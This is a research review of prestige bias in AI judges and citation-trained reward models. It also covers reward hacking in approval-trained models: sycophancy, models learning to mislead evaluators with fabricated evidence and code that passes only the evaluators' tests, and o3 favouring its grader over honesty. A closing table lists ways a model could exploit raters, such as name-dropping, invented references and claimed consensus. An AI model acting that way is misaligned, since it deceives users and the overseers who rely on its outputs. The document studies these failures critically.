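Newer models can still favor famous authors. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 600 submissions to ICLR 2026. They described the author as little established, mid-career, or a well-known researcher with more than 100,000 citations. Four models gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on a 0–10 scale when the author was described as well known rather than little established. The increase was 0.5 points for Claude Opus 5, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such increase.

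Showing the models the full paper instead of just the abstract reduced the average gap only from 0.39 to 0.32 points. The 0.32 figure is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues report both 0.32 and 0.18 for the same setup.

The researchers also studied human ratings at the same conference, which hides authors' names from reviewers. Some authors had posted their papers online before review, so reviewers could have found out who wrote them. Ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions for all papers. The rise from the least to the most prestigious institutions was about 0.06 to 0.19 points larger for the posted papers, depending on how the researchers combined the authors' affiliations.

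This effect is smaller than in most of the AI models, but AI judges aren't necessarily more biased. The prompts included the author's reputation, whereas many human reviewers of posted papers probably never saw the author's name. Authors who post early may also differ from those who don't.

Other comparisons make the AI judges look less biased than people. In Howell and colleagues' audit, a less prestigious university raised the odds of a rejection recommendation by about 8%. At WSDM, a top university raised the odds of a positive human review by 58%. But Howell and colleagues used papers that a leading journal had already published, so few were close to rejection. AI and human reviewers usually favor the same kinds of authors, but only an experiment that gives both the same papers and author information could show which are more biased.

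In Alharbi's study, affiliation didn't affect how many planted errors the AI judges found, just as famous names didn't affect how many errors the orthopedics reviewers found. But the AI judges missed so many errors that this is weak evidence of impartiality. With an ordinary prompt, they found only 12%.

### Blind prompts

Developers can hide names from an AI judge more easily than from a human reviewer, because the judge receives only what they put in the prompt. Hiding names is probably safer than telling the judge to ignore them, as the prompt Lambert reprints does. Howell and colleagues cite research in which instructions to be fair produced only superficial or unstable reductions in bias.

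An AI judge may lose little accuracy when names are hidden. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), finance papers that an AI scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in a top-three finance journal within two years. Their authors' universities, earlier publications in those journals and editorial experience didn't predict publication. However, a conference had already selected all the papers, and that selection may have removed weaker papers by less prominent authors.

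An AI judge may be able to identify who wrote a paper without seeing the name. In Howell and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten papers. The published versions appeared after the model's training data ended, but earlier drafts and news coverage had already circulated. The researchers had to change the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify anyone. Alharbi also removed acknowledgments and reference lists, which can reveal the authors through the people they thank and the work they cite.

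A new answer from a policy has no earlier draft that the judge could have memorized, but the judge could still associate its phrasing with a leading laboratory. These audits can't measure that effect because they changed the authors' details but not the papers' style.

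## Models trained on citations, review scores and journal decisions

The name-swap audits tested general-purpose models as judges. Several research groups have now trained models specifically to predict which papers other scientists will cite, score highly or publish in leading journals. The groups want AI to recognize promising research before anyone has carried it out, when there is no proof or experiment to check. But fame can affect citations, review scores and journal decisions, so the models may learn to predict reputation along with quality.

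### A judge that predicts citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* starts with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv through 2024. The researchers paired papers from the same subfield and around the same date, because citation habits differ between fields and older papers have had longer to collect citations. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This gave them 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

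A language model then read the titles, abstracts and dates of the two papers, wrote out its reasoning, and predicted which paper had more citations. The reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers trained several judges this way, including two based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

To test the judges, the researchers showed them each new pair of papers twice, once in each order. An answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

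| Which paper has more or higher: | 4B before training | 4B after | 30B before training | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (main test) | 58.1% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations (papers from 2025) | 64.7% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations (biology preprints) | 53.1% | 56.3% | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 65.3% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 70.5% | 82.6% | 78.1% | 86.3% |

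The larger judge improved from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers from 2025, which were published after the release of its base model. This helps to rule out memorization as the explanation. A language model may have memorized which older papers became famous, and in one example the judge's output included a citation count for a well-known software library.

The result for online attention is less reassuring. The attention score counts mentions in places such as news, social media and blogs, and the researchers note that it doesn't measure scientific quality. A judge that predicts this score about as well as it predicts citations may have learned what gets a paper noticed.

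### Rewarding ideas that the judge prefers

The researchers then used the smaller judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper, the model wrote eight follow-up ideas, each with its own title and abstract. The judge compared every idea with the other seven, and an idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won, so an idea that beat five others received 5/7.

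After training on 4,000 papers, the 30-billion-parameter policy's ideas won 81.5% of comparisons with its ideas from before training, and the 4-billion-parameter policy's won 76.5%. The results were about the same for papers published later in the year. The larger policy also won 54.2% of comparisons with three leading general-purpose models, up from 30.3% before training, but it still lost to Google's Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won.

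AI models, not scientists, judged these contests. The graders were GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, also the three models competing against the policy, so each helped to grade contests involving its own ideas. They used the same prompt as the judge that supplied the reward, an instruction to say which paper has the higher citation count. The win rates therefore show that the policy learned to write ideas that AI models predict people will cite. If the judge and the graders share a bias, exploiting it would raise both the reward and the win rate.

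The graders' stated reasons suggest that such a bias could favor branding and trendiness. Gemini 3 Pro preferred one of the trained policy's ideas partly because it was "better-branded", and another partly for its "trending" methods. On pairs of real papers, the three graders' majority vote picked the more cited one 84.4% of the time, but those papers, unlike the policy's ideas, didn't come from a model trained to win over an AI judge.

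The policy could also exploit the judge by inventing results, because it writes each idea as the abstract of a finished paper. The published examples report successful experiments that nobody ran. One claims that a system for financial reasoning makes fewer errors than existing models. In the real abstracts used to train the judge, such a claim was usually based on some work, but the policy can make one without doing any. The ideas from before training also contain such claims, and three examples are too few to show whether training made them more common or more ambitious. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was very weak (a coefficient of 0.001), so it would have done little to prevent either change.

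### Comparing papers by the same author

The judge is not given authors' names, but it could still learn to recognize work from famous laboratories by its topic or style. To check this, the researchers collected papers by computer science professors from 2015 to 2024 and built 541 pairs, each with two papers by the same professor in the same subfield and calendar quarter. Another 245 pairs matched papers closely on topic, based on the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Training improved the two judges by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these two sets.

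A judge that had only learned to recognize famous laboratories would have improved little on pairs by the same professor. So the judges must have learned something about the papers themselves, or at least about differences between papers from the same laboratory. Because the pairs were matched by quarter, the professor was also about equally famous when both papers appeared, but one paper may have had a more famous co-author.

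The smaller judge, which supplied the reward, gained 20.6 points of accuracy on the computer science papers in the main test, but no more than 11.8 on either controlled set. Some of its gain in the main test may have come from clues about authors or topics, though matched papers may also simply be harder to tell apart. The larger judge gained 10.1 points on the computer science papers in the main test, so its improvement shrank little, if at all, on the controlled sets.

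Matching on author can't show that a judge is free of status bias. In the earlier formula, r = q + βs, two papers from the same laboratory have about the same prestige, s, so βs adds about the same amount to both scores. A judge would therefore pick the same winner whether it gave prestige no weight or a lot. The test shows that the judge responds to something other than prestige. To measure how strongly it responds to prestige, researchers would have to vary the signs of prestige and keep the rest of the abstract the same.

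The judge's reasoning shows that it can use a company's reputation to choose between papers. In one example, it compared a report on Google's Gemini 2.5 with a paper about software for extracting information from text. It inferred from the name Gemini that Google had written the report, and chose it partly for its "brand power." In another, it argued that "OpenAI's reputation also amplifies the reach of the paper." Both choices were correct, because people do cite famous companies' papers more. The researchers picked both examples to illustrate the larger judge's reasoning, so the examples don't show how often it relies on a brand. A policy trained with this judge can easily propose an idea built around Gemini, which might earn it credit for Google's reputation even though Google had no part in the idea.

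A topic's popularity can also affect the comparisons despite both controls. A professor may publish one paper on a popular subject and another on an obscure one in the same quarter, and papers in the second set of pairs only need to have similar topics. In another example, the judge correctly chose a report on Kimi k1.5, a language model, over a paper with formally verified proofs. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* praises the judge for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield." Giving less weight to such rigor helps predict citations, but it is the wrong thing to reward if a developer wants rigorous research.

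The researchers matched authors only in the test, so fame could still affect the labels in the 720,341 training pairs. A developer could match authors in the training pairs too, so that a laboratory's overall reputation wouldn't decide which paper gets the better label. But matching on that scale would be hard, since ten years of papers by computer science professors yielded only 541 pairs under the test's strict rules. The researchers acknowledge that their controls can't remove every bias in citations.

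### Journal rank as the label

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to training on citations because citations build up over years and depend on journals' prestige and authors' networks. They instead train models on the rank of the journal that accepted a paper, since editors make that decision before the citations arrive.

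Gong and colleagues sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". An AI model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the journal and the authors' names. The researchers then trained models on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches per field to predict the journal's tier, and tested them on articles published after June 2025. The best model in each field was right from 55.0% of the time in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for random guessing.

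In management, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members to rate the pitches.

| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best trained model | 59.2% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, individually | 36.2% |
| Eleven leading AI models, average | 31.1% |

The comparison gives the trained model an advantage. The researchers asked the experts to rate the quality of each idea but scored their answers on whether they matched the journal's tier, which the model had been trained to predict on 4,479 examples. If an excellent idea appeared in a minor journal, an expert who recognized its quality would be marked wrong, while a model that correctly predicted the journal's tier would be marked right.

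Every article in a journal gets the same label, so anything that distinguishes one journal's articles from another's can help the model predict the label. The "limited" tier includes regional, specialized and new journals, as well as some from outside the field, such as tourism journals classified under sociology. A model could learn to put sociology pitches about hotels in the lowest tier without learning anything about what makes sociology good. If regional journals mostly publish research about their own region, the model could also learn to mark down work about certain countries, which would disadvantage the people most likely to do that work.

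Gong and colleagues saw this kind of matching when they gave leading AI models a prompt that mentioned lists of journals. The models matched pitches to types of journal by style and topic instead of evaluating the ideas. The researchers left that prompt out of their main comparison. They argue that the trained models can't be relying on surface cues alone, because untrained models would then have done better than chance. But the training examples teach a model which cues go with which tier in this dataset, so untrained models could perform at chance even if the trained models relied only on those cues.

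Their other tests give mixed evidence. When they cut the pitches to two or three sentences, a trained version of GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it wasn't relying mainly on the details of the wording. The much smaller GPT-4.1 nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The version of GPT-4.1 trained on management averaged only 37.9% in the other seven fields, not far above the roughly 32% that leading models scored without such training. A model that had mainly learned to recognize good ideas should have done better, although standards may differ between fields.

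Journal rank isn't independent of citations either. In seven of the eight fields, the researchers checked experts' journal rankings against measures that included the impact factor, which is based on citations. A journal's reputation can also attract better papers, in which case its rank is some evidence of their quality, but it can't distinguish between papers in the same journal.

### Citations as a reward for reviewing

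Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, use citations to train an AI reviewer. They first taught a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate reviews of machine learning papers, then rewarded it for giving ratings that matched the papers' later citations. The target rating is the number of citations divided by 5, up to a maximum of 10. If c is the number of citations and x the model's rating from 1 to 10, the reward is:

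10 − 1.8 × |x − target| + 4 if c is above 150 and x is at least 7

A paper with 200 citations has a target of 10. A rating of 7 receives a reward of 10 − 5.4 + 4 = 8.6, while a rating of 6 does not get the 4-point bonus and receives 2.8.

The formula does not adjust for the size of a field. Suppose the best paper in a small specialty has 15 citations, so its target is 3. A rating of 3 earns the full 10 points. A rating of 9, which specialists might consider fair, earns 10 − 10.8 = −0.8, which the system raises to its minimum of 1. A weak paper on a popular topic might have 50 citations, which gives it a target of 10. The reward therefore trains the reviewer to prefer popular topics. Rasool and colleagues list this as a limitation and warn that the system could encourage citation chasing and reinforce existing biases.

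They tested the reviewer mainly on the 1,000 most cited papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. Its ratings correlated with citations at 0.776, compared with 0.492 for the human reviewers' ratings. On highly cited papers that had been accepted the first time, both correlations were much lower, at 0.427 and 0.18. The 0.492 is also hard to reconcile with the small gap between the average human ratings for the most cited tenth of the rejected papers (5.32) and the least cited tenth (5.06).

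The paper's most practical claim is that the system scored 10.2% of the high-impact rejected papers at least 7 out of 10, while human reviewers did so for 1.8%. But the system rated the 1,000 papers almost a point higher than people did on average, and the least cited tenth 0.31 points higher. Some of the extra papers would therefore have reached 7 with any reviewer who gave higher scores. A fairer test would have the system and the reviewers recommend the same number of papers, then count how many became influential.

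Replacing review scores with citations also has a drawback. ICLR, one of the main sources of the papers, used double-blind review throughout the period, so the training moves the reviewer away from largely blind judgments and toward citations, which an author's fame can affect.

### Judgment that no single reviewer has

The case for using these records anyway is that they may contain knowledge that developers can't get by asking experts. Gong and colleagues draw on the idea of tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't put into words. They cite an analysis of 48 studies in which reviewers of the same paper agreed only slightly more often than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet journals, which combine thousands of such opinions over decades, sort papers into fairly stable ranks. They argue that the record therefore holds a collective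 judgment that neither a reviewer nor written instructions could express. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* makes a similar argument about citations, drawing on David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

Combining many opinions can bring out a judgment that is invisible in any one of them, but it also brings out biases that reviewers share, such as the effect of the famous byline in the earlier example.

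The best evidence that the citation record contains more than reputation comes from the ICLR review scores. Training the judge only on citations made it better at predicting scores from reviewers who, from 2018 on, couldn't see authors' names. Fame can't easily explain that improvement, although reviewers and citing authors may like the same fashionable topics. The test was also easy, because it paired papers from the top tenth of scores with papers from the bottom tenth, and the median gap was 6.1 points on a 10-point scale. A judge could pass this test and still be unable to help choose between two good papers.

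The claim that this judgment is available nowhere else is weaker. When the researchers trained the larger Scientific Thinker with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter judge that had not been trained on citations, its ideas won 73.0% of contests against those from before training. With the citation-trained judge, they won 81.5%. The ordinary judge therefore achieved almost three quarters of the citation-trained judge's improvement over an even 50%.

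The management results follow the same pattern. Before training, GPT-4.1 was close to chance at naming tiers, but it picked the higher-tier pitch from a pair 76.0% of the time. Training raised this to 84.3%. Much of the untrained model's difficulty was therefore in knowing where the lines between tiers fall. The experts seem to have had the same difficulty, since they agreed much more on the rough order of the pitches than on their exact tiers.

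### One scientist's taste

A combined record also hides disagreement about which research is worth doing. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to learn individual scientists' preferences instead. Their system scores each research proposal on six criteria, such as novelty, generality and depth. It starts with weights and rules that represent researchers' preferences in general, then adjusts them to fit one person's choices between pairs of proposals.

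Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 choices for training and 10 for testing. The score is the share of test choices that the system predicted correctly in both orders, with more weight on choices the researcher was confident about. The personalized system scored 0.693 and the general preferences alone scored 0.680, a difference of about one of the 70 test choices.

The study gives clearer evidence that scientists disagree. Two researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals. The system's scores for those proposals were the same for both researchers. One may care more about new concepts, for example, and the other about how widely a method applies. A reward model trained on their combined choices would treat this disagreement as noise, even if each researcher was consistent.

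Fan and colleagues also tried taking the general preferences from the citation-trained judge. After the same personal adjustments, this version scored 0.644, compared with 0.693 for the system's own general preferences. The sample is too small to show that citations are a worse starting point, and the system's own preferences can also reflect reputation. They come from a panel of AI judges that were given each project's outcome, which can include its citations and the community's reaction. Fan and colleagues use this information to correct mistakes, such as a high novelty score based only on a proposal's own claims. But if a project was well received because its authors were famous, knowing the outcome would make the judges more biased.

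A scientist's direct choices avoid that problem because they don't depend on how other people later received the work. They still reflect the scientist's own biases, with no other raters to average them out.

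## What models trained on approval have learned to exploit

Researchers have studied chatbots trained on people's approval for longer than they have studied models trained on citations or journal ranks. A chatbot's answers are usually unsigned, so it can't benefit directly from an author's fame. But it can win approval by agreeing with the user, sounding authoritative, or formatting an answer to look thorough.

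### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, usually through agreement or flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, the assistants gave feedback on the same poem, argument or mathematical solution, and only what the user said about it changed. They were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it. In another test, the user responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

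Sharma and colleagues tested whether human raters had encouraged models to agree with users by analyzing 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used a statistical model to predict people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. People also preferred truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

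Six percentage points can still matter in training. In the Bradley-Terry formula, raising the rate at which an answer is chosen from 50% to 56% corresponds to raising its reward by about 0.24. With the drift penalty from the earlier example (λ = 0.1), training would multiply the odds of the favored answer by about 11.

When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so the reward can't be the only source of its sycophancy.

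The effect of agreement also persists when ratings are averaged across raters, which is one of the four conditions for exploitation. Unlike an author with a fixed nationality, a chatbot can read each user's opinion in the prompt and agree with it, so a mixed pool of raters gives no protection.

Raters can reward a sycophantic answer even when it doesn't flatter them. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, then showed crowd-workers a reply that agreed and a reply that corrected the user. The workers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They weren't the users who held the misconception and had no opinion of their own to protect, so when they chose the agreeing reply, it must have been more persuasive. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model preferred the agreeing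 reply 45% of the time.

### Answers that convince without being correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more persuasive. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The reading model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers took the correct verdicts from people who had worked without a time limit.

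Two reward models were tried for the reading task. The general one had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The other had learned from people's judgments of arguments like those in the experiment. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, a rule based on how the students checked code.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, specific reward | Programming |
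|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| Evaluators' errors before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' errors after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely changed. After the models were trained with the specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

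The reading model had also invented evidence before training, sometimes nonsensically, but people found its inventions more convincing after training. In one example, an evaluator agreed with the model's answer because it cited economic figures attributed to named researchers. Wen and colleagues classify that evidence as fabricated. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests. One of its programs passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program, yet the evaluator's tests caught only the untrained model's errors.

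The students judged the trained model's programs less accurately even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540). Models trained with true correctness as the reward became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem appeared in a commercial product in 2025. An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25 flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

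The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the case is weaker evidence about thumbs-up votes than an experiment that changed only the reward would be.

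The release is better evidence about testing. Beforehand, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up votes, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. The results looked good, as did the company's other evaluations. But users who reward flattery in training will also reward it in a trial, so their votes can't expose the bias. Some expert testers had warned that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release tests didn't include one for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users seemed to like the update.

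### Sycophancy in 2026

More recent research distinguishes between habits that models learn from human writing and habits that appear in later training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from "base" models trained only to predict text to finished assistants. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with a claim about the answer and varied who made the claim.

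Earlier studies mostly counted how often a model changed its answer, which depends on both how strongly a claim influences the model and how sure the model was to begin with. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%, a lead of 2.1 on the logarithmic scale that Yao and colleagues use. A claim that reduces this lead by 1.5 has influenced the model a lot, but the answer stays the same. Later training makes models surer of their answers, so they can change fewer answers even if claims influence them as much as before.

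Haverals and Martin couldn't tell whether AI judges had learned their bias toward human authors from human writing or from preference training. Yao and colleagues separated the two and found that every base model gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source even before preference training. This suggests that deference to experts comes from human writing. Such deference isn't always a mistake, since professors are right more often than unreliable sources. But the models also gave weight to a professor's claim when it contradicted their own correct answer.

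Models learned to give in to users' objections during training after the base model stage. When a user objected without giving a reason or another answer, base models largely kept their answers, while every version trained further dropped its answers more often than its base model did. When the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained versions gave up answers they were sure of about as often as answers they were unsure of. A model that treated the objection as evidence would have kept the answers it was sure of.

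Yao and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial products, and most of the models they did test had 7 or 8 billion parameters. They cite earlier studies in which chat models abandoned correct answers on 10–80% of questions, depending on the model and the wording of the objection. Any single rate of sycophancy is hard to interpret because the range is so wide.

The word "sycophancy" may cover several different behaviors. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations that put social pressure on a model. A classifier that read only the answers identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but from the 14th layer onward, the model's internal activations separated the modes perfectly. A penalty that removes one kind of sycophancy might therefore leave another that looks almost the same. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025),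 in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, note that researchers rarely check whether people actually perceive the answers as sycophantic.

### Small preferences in reward models

Reward models can favor a feature much more consistently than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions so that the feature was stronger, then rewrite them again without it. Three people, four reward models and three AI judges compared each pair.

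The models' choices differed from those of the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a positive correlation with a reward model's (+0.36).

The results for individual biases differed widely from the averages. People liked lists almost as much as the reward models did, and most of the disagreement was about jargon and vagueness. People and the reward models both chose sycophantic answers about half the time, while the AI judges chose them about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with an AI judge might therefore get more flattery.

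Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. They conclude that the usual training process magnifies small imbalances like these.

Some of that magnification arises because researchers count how often a reward model scores one answer higher, not by how much. If people choose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, the best-fitting reward for jargon is only about 0.18 points. But a reward model that adds 0.18 points will score the answer with jargon higher every time two answers are otherwise equal, so its preference will look like 100% instead of 54.4%. This counting method can't explain why the reward models favored features that people slightly disliked in the controlled comparisons.

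A few hundred comparisons can bias a reward model. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with about 71,600 pairs and removed every answer that contained a list or bold text. A reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list 51% of the time when two answers were otherwise identical. Adding roughly 500 pairs in which the answer with a list always won raised this to 77.5%. The same amount of data favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Real raters' choices are less consistent than these artificial pairs, so a natural bias would probably need more examples.

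Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with the biased reward models. The policies used more lists and bold text, especially when they kept writing new answers for the reward model to score instead of learning from a fixed set. The researchers attribute the increase to how much easier it is to change an answer's format than to improve its content. Even the reward model trained on data without lists or bold text made both more common in one policy, which had used them often from the start.

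Newer reward models have some of the same biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader of a public ranking. For each reward model, the paper used only questions the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, then added a suggestion from the user. An ideal reward model would favor the user's suggested answer only when it was correct, and would always do so then.

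| Reward model | Backed the user's wrong answer | Backed the user's correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The reward models also gave higher scores to confident answers. When a correct answer began by expressing uncertainty, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The position of an answer in a list of options changed the results by 2–28%. Only the oldest model gave higher scores to long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, gave long correct answers such low scores that short wrong ones sometimes scored higher.

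Fein and colleagues also found a slight correlation between rewards and how closely a text resembled the writing of particular AI models. It averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2–0.4 for some models. Some styles may simply go with better answers, but the result shows how a reward model could respond to the source of an unsigned text.

A reward model can inherit biases from the language model it was built from, as well as learn them from its raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They cite two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma rated versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored "Freedom." The difference persisted when the researchers trained their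 own reward models on identical data. If base models already defer to professors, a reward model could favor signs of authority even if its raters don't.

### Habits that accompany good answers

Unbiased raters can also end up rewarding a habit that has nothing to do with quality. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a model whose better answers tended to mention "AI" and whose worse answers didn't. They used GPT-4.1 to rank the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it preferred the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two answers had similar content.

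The better answers won, and they usually mentioned "AI". In 41.2% of the pairs GPT-4.1 judged, the winner contained the word and the loser didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. The imbalance was similar with human raters (36.1% compared with 1.3%). A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices then scored answers that mentioned "AI" about 0.6 points higher than similar answers that didn't. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%.

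Correcting the reward model wouldn't fully solve this problem. When Hahm and colleagues picked the best of several answers using outside reward models that didn't favor the word, the word still became more common. In the formula r = q + βs, this can happen even if β is zero, as long as s is correlated with quality. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing with the unbiased judge in the best-of-16 example raises quality by 1.77 and s by about 0.88.

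Researchers deliberately linked a particular word to higher-quality answers. When answers with the word were only slightly better than those without it, picking the best of 16 raised the share containing the word from 11.0% to 33.2%. The effect disappeared when the two kinds of answers were equally good. It also occurred with more harmful habits, such as promoting Tesla or Coca-Cola. Whether such links arise in ordinary training remains an open question.

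A prestigious laboratory's phrases could spread in the same way if its papers are better on average. Raters would choose those papers on merit, and the policy would learn the phrases along with whatever made the papers good.

### Siding with the grader

A model could also work out what its grader wants and aim for that directly. This is hard to detect because when the grader and the developers want the same thing, a model that serves the grader behaves just like one that serves the developers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what the grader and the developers wanted.

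Researchers made two copies each of an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents describing an automated grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

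| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the early version's behavior by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The tendency to side with the grader over users or leadership also rose on average during training across 14 other coding tests, which involved harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. The balance between users and leadership changed comparatively little.

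Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party. Other differences between the two sets of documents could still have affected the results. The early version of o3 broke fewer promises after reading either set than before, so the documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent. The tests don't show how the released o3, which had safety training, would behave, and the grader was a program instead of a person.

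If the same tendency extends to human or AI raters, a model wouldn't have to discover their biases by trial and error. Training normally can't reinforce a behavior that the model never shows, but a model that has read that reviewers favor famous laboratories could try imitating such a laboratory from the start. This is an inference, since Højmark and colleagues didn't test beliefs about reputation.

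### Which factors a model can exploit

A model can't acquire most of the advantages that sway human judges, but it can write text that imitates them. In the table, "observed" means researchers or developers have seen the behavior grow during training or reward-based selection. The other two labels are inferences. "Plausible" means the conditions for exploitation could hold, and "unlikely" means a model normally can't control the factor.

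| Factor | Evidence in people | Can a model control it? | Form it would take | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author fame | Strong: a laureate's name cut rejections of one paper from 48% to 23% | Not its own fame, but it can mention or imitate famous people | Name-dropping, a famous author's style | Plausible (inference) |
| Institution | Mixed: a clear advantage at WSDM, almost none in a survey of 4,147 scientists | Not its affiliation, but it can borrow a brand or style | Ideas built around a famous company's product, a laboratory's typical phrases | Plausible (inference) |
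| Endorsement by the eminent | Moderate: a laureate's support predicted Nobel Prizes, perhaps because laureates judge well | It can cite or invent support | Quoted authorities, invented references | Observed for convincing invented evidence; plausible for endorsements (inference) |
| Shared identity | Strong in Nobel nominations, unclear at WSDM | Yes, if the prompt reveals something about the user | Mirroring the user's opinions, background or way of speaking | Observed for opinions; plausible for nationality or gender (inference) |
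| Reciprocity | Moderate: advertising jurors favored people who had rewarded them | It can praise, but it can rarely return a real favor | Praise for the user or the user's work | Observed for praise; unlikely for exchanged favors (inference) |
| Earlier ratings | Strong: one false upvote raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average | Not the votes, but it can claim support | Claims that most experts or users agree | Unlikely for real votes; plausible for claimed consensus (inference) |
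| Order | Moderate: early performers did worse in music contests | Not its place among the candidates, but it can order its own text | The most appealing claim placed first | Unlikely for place; plausible within an answer (inference) |
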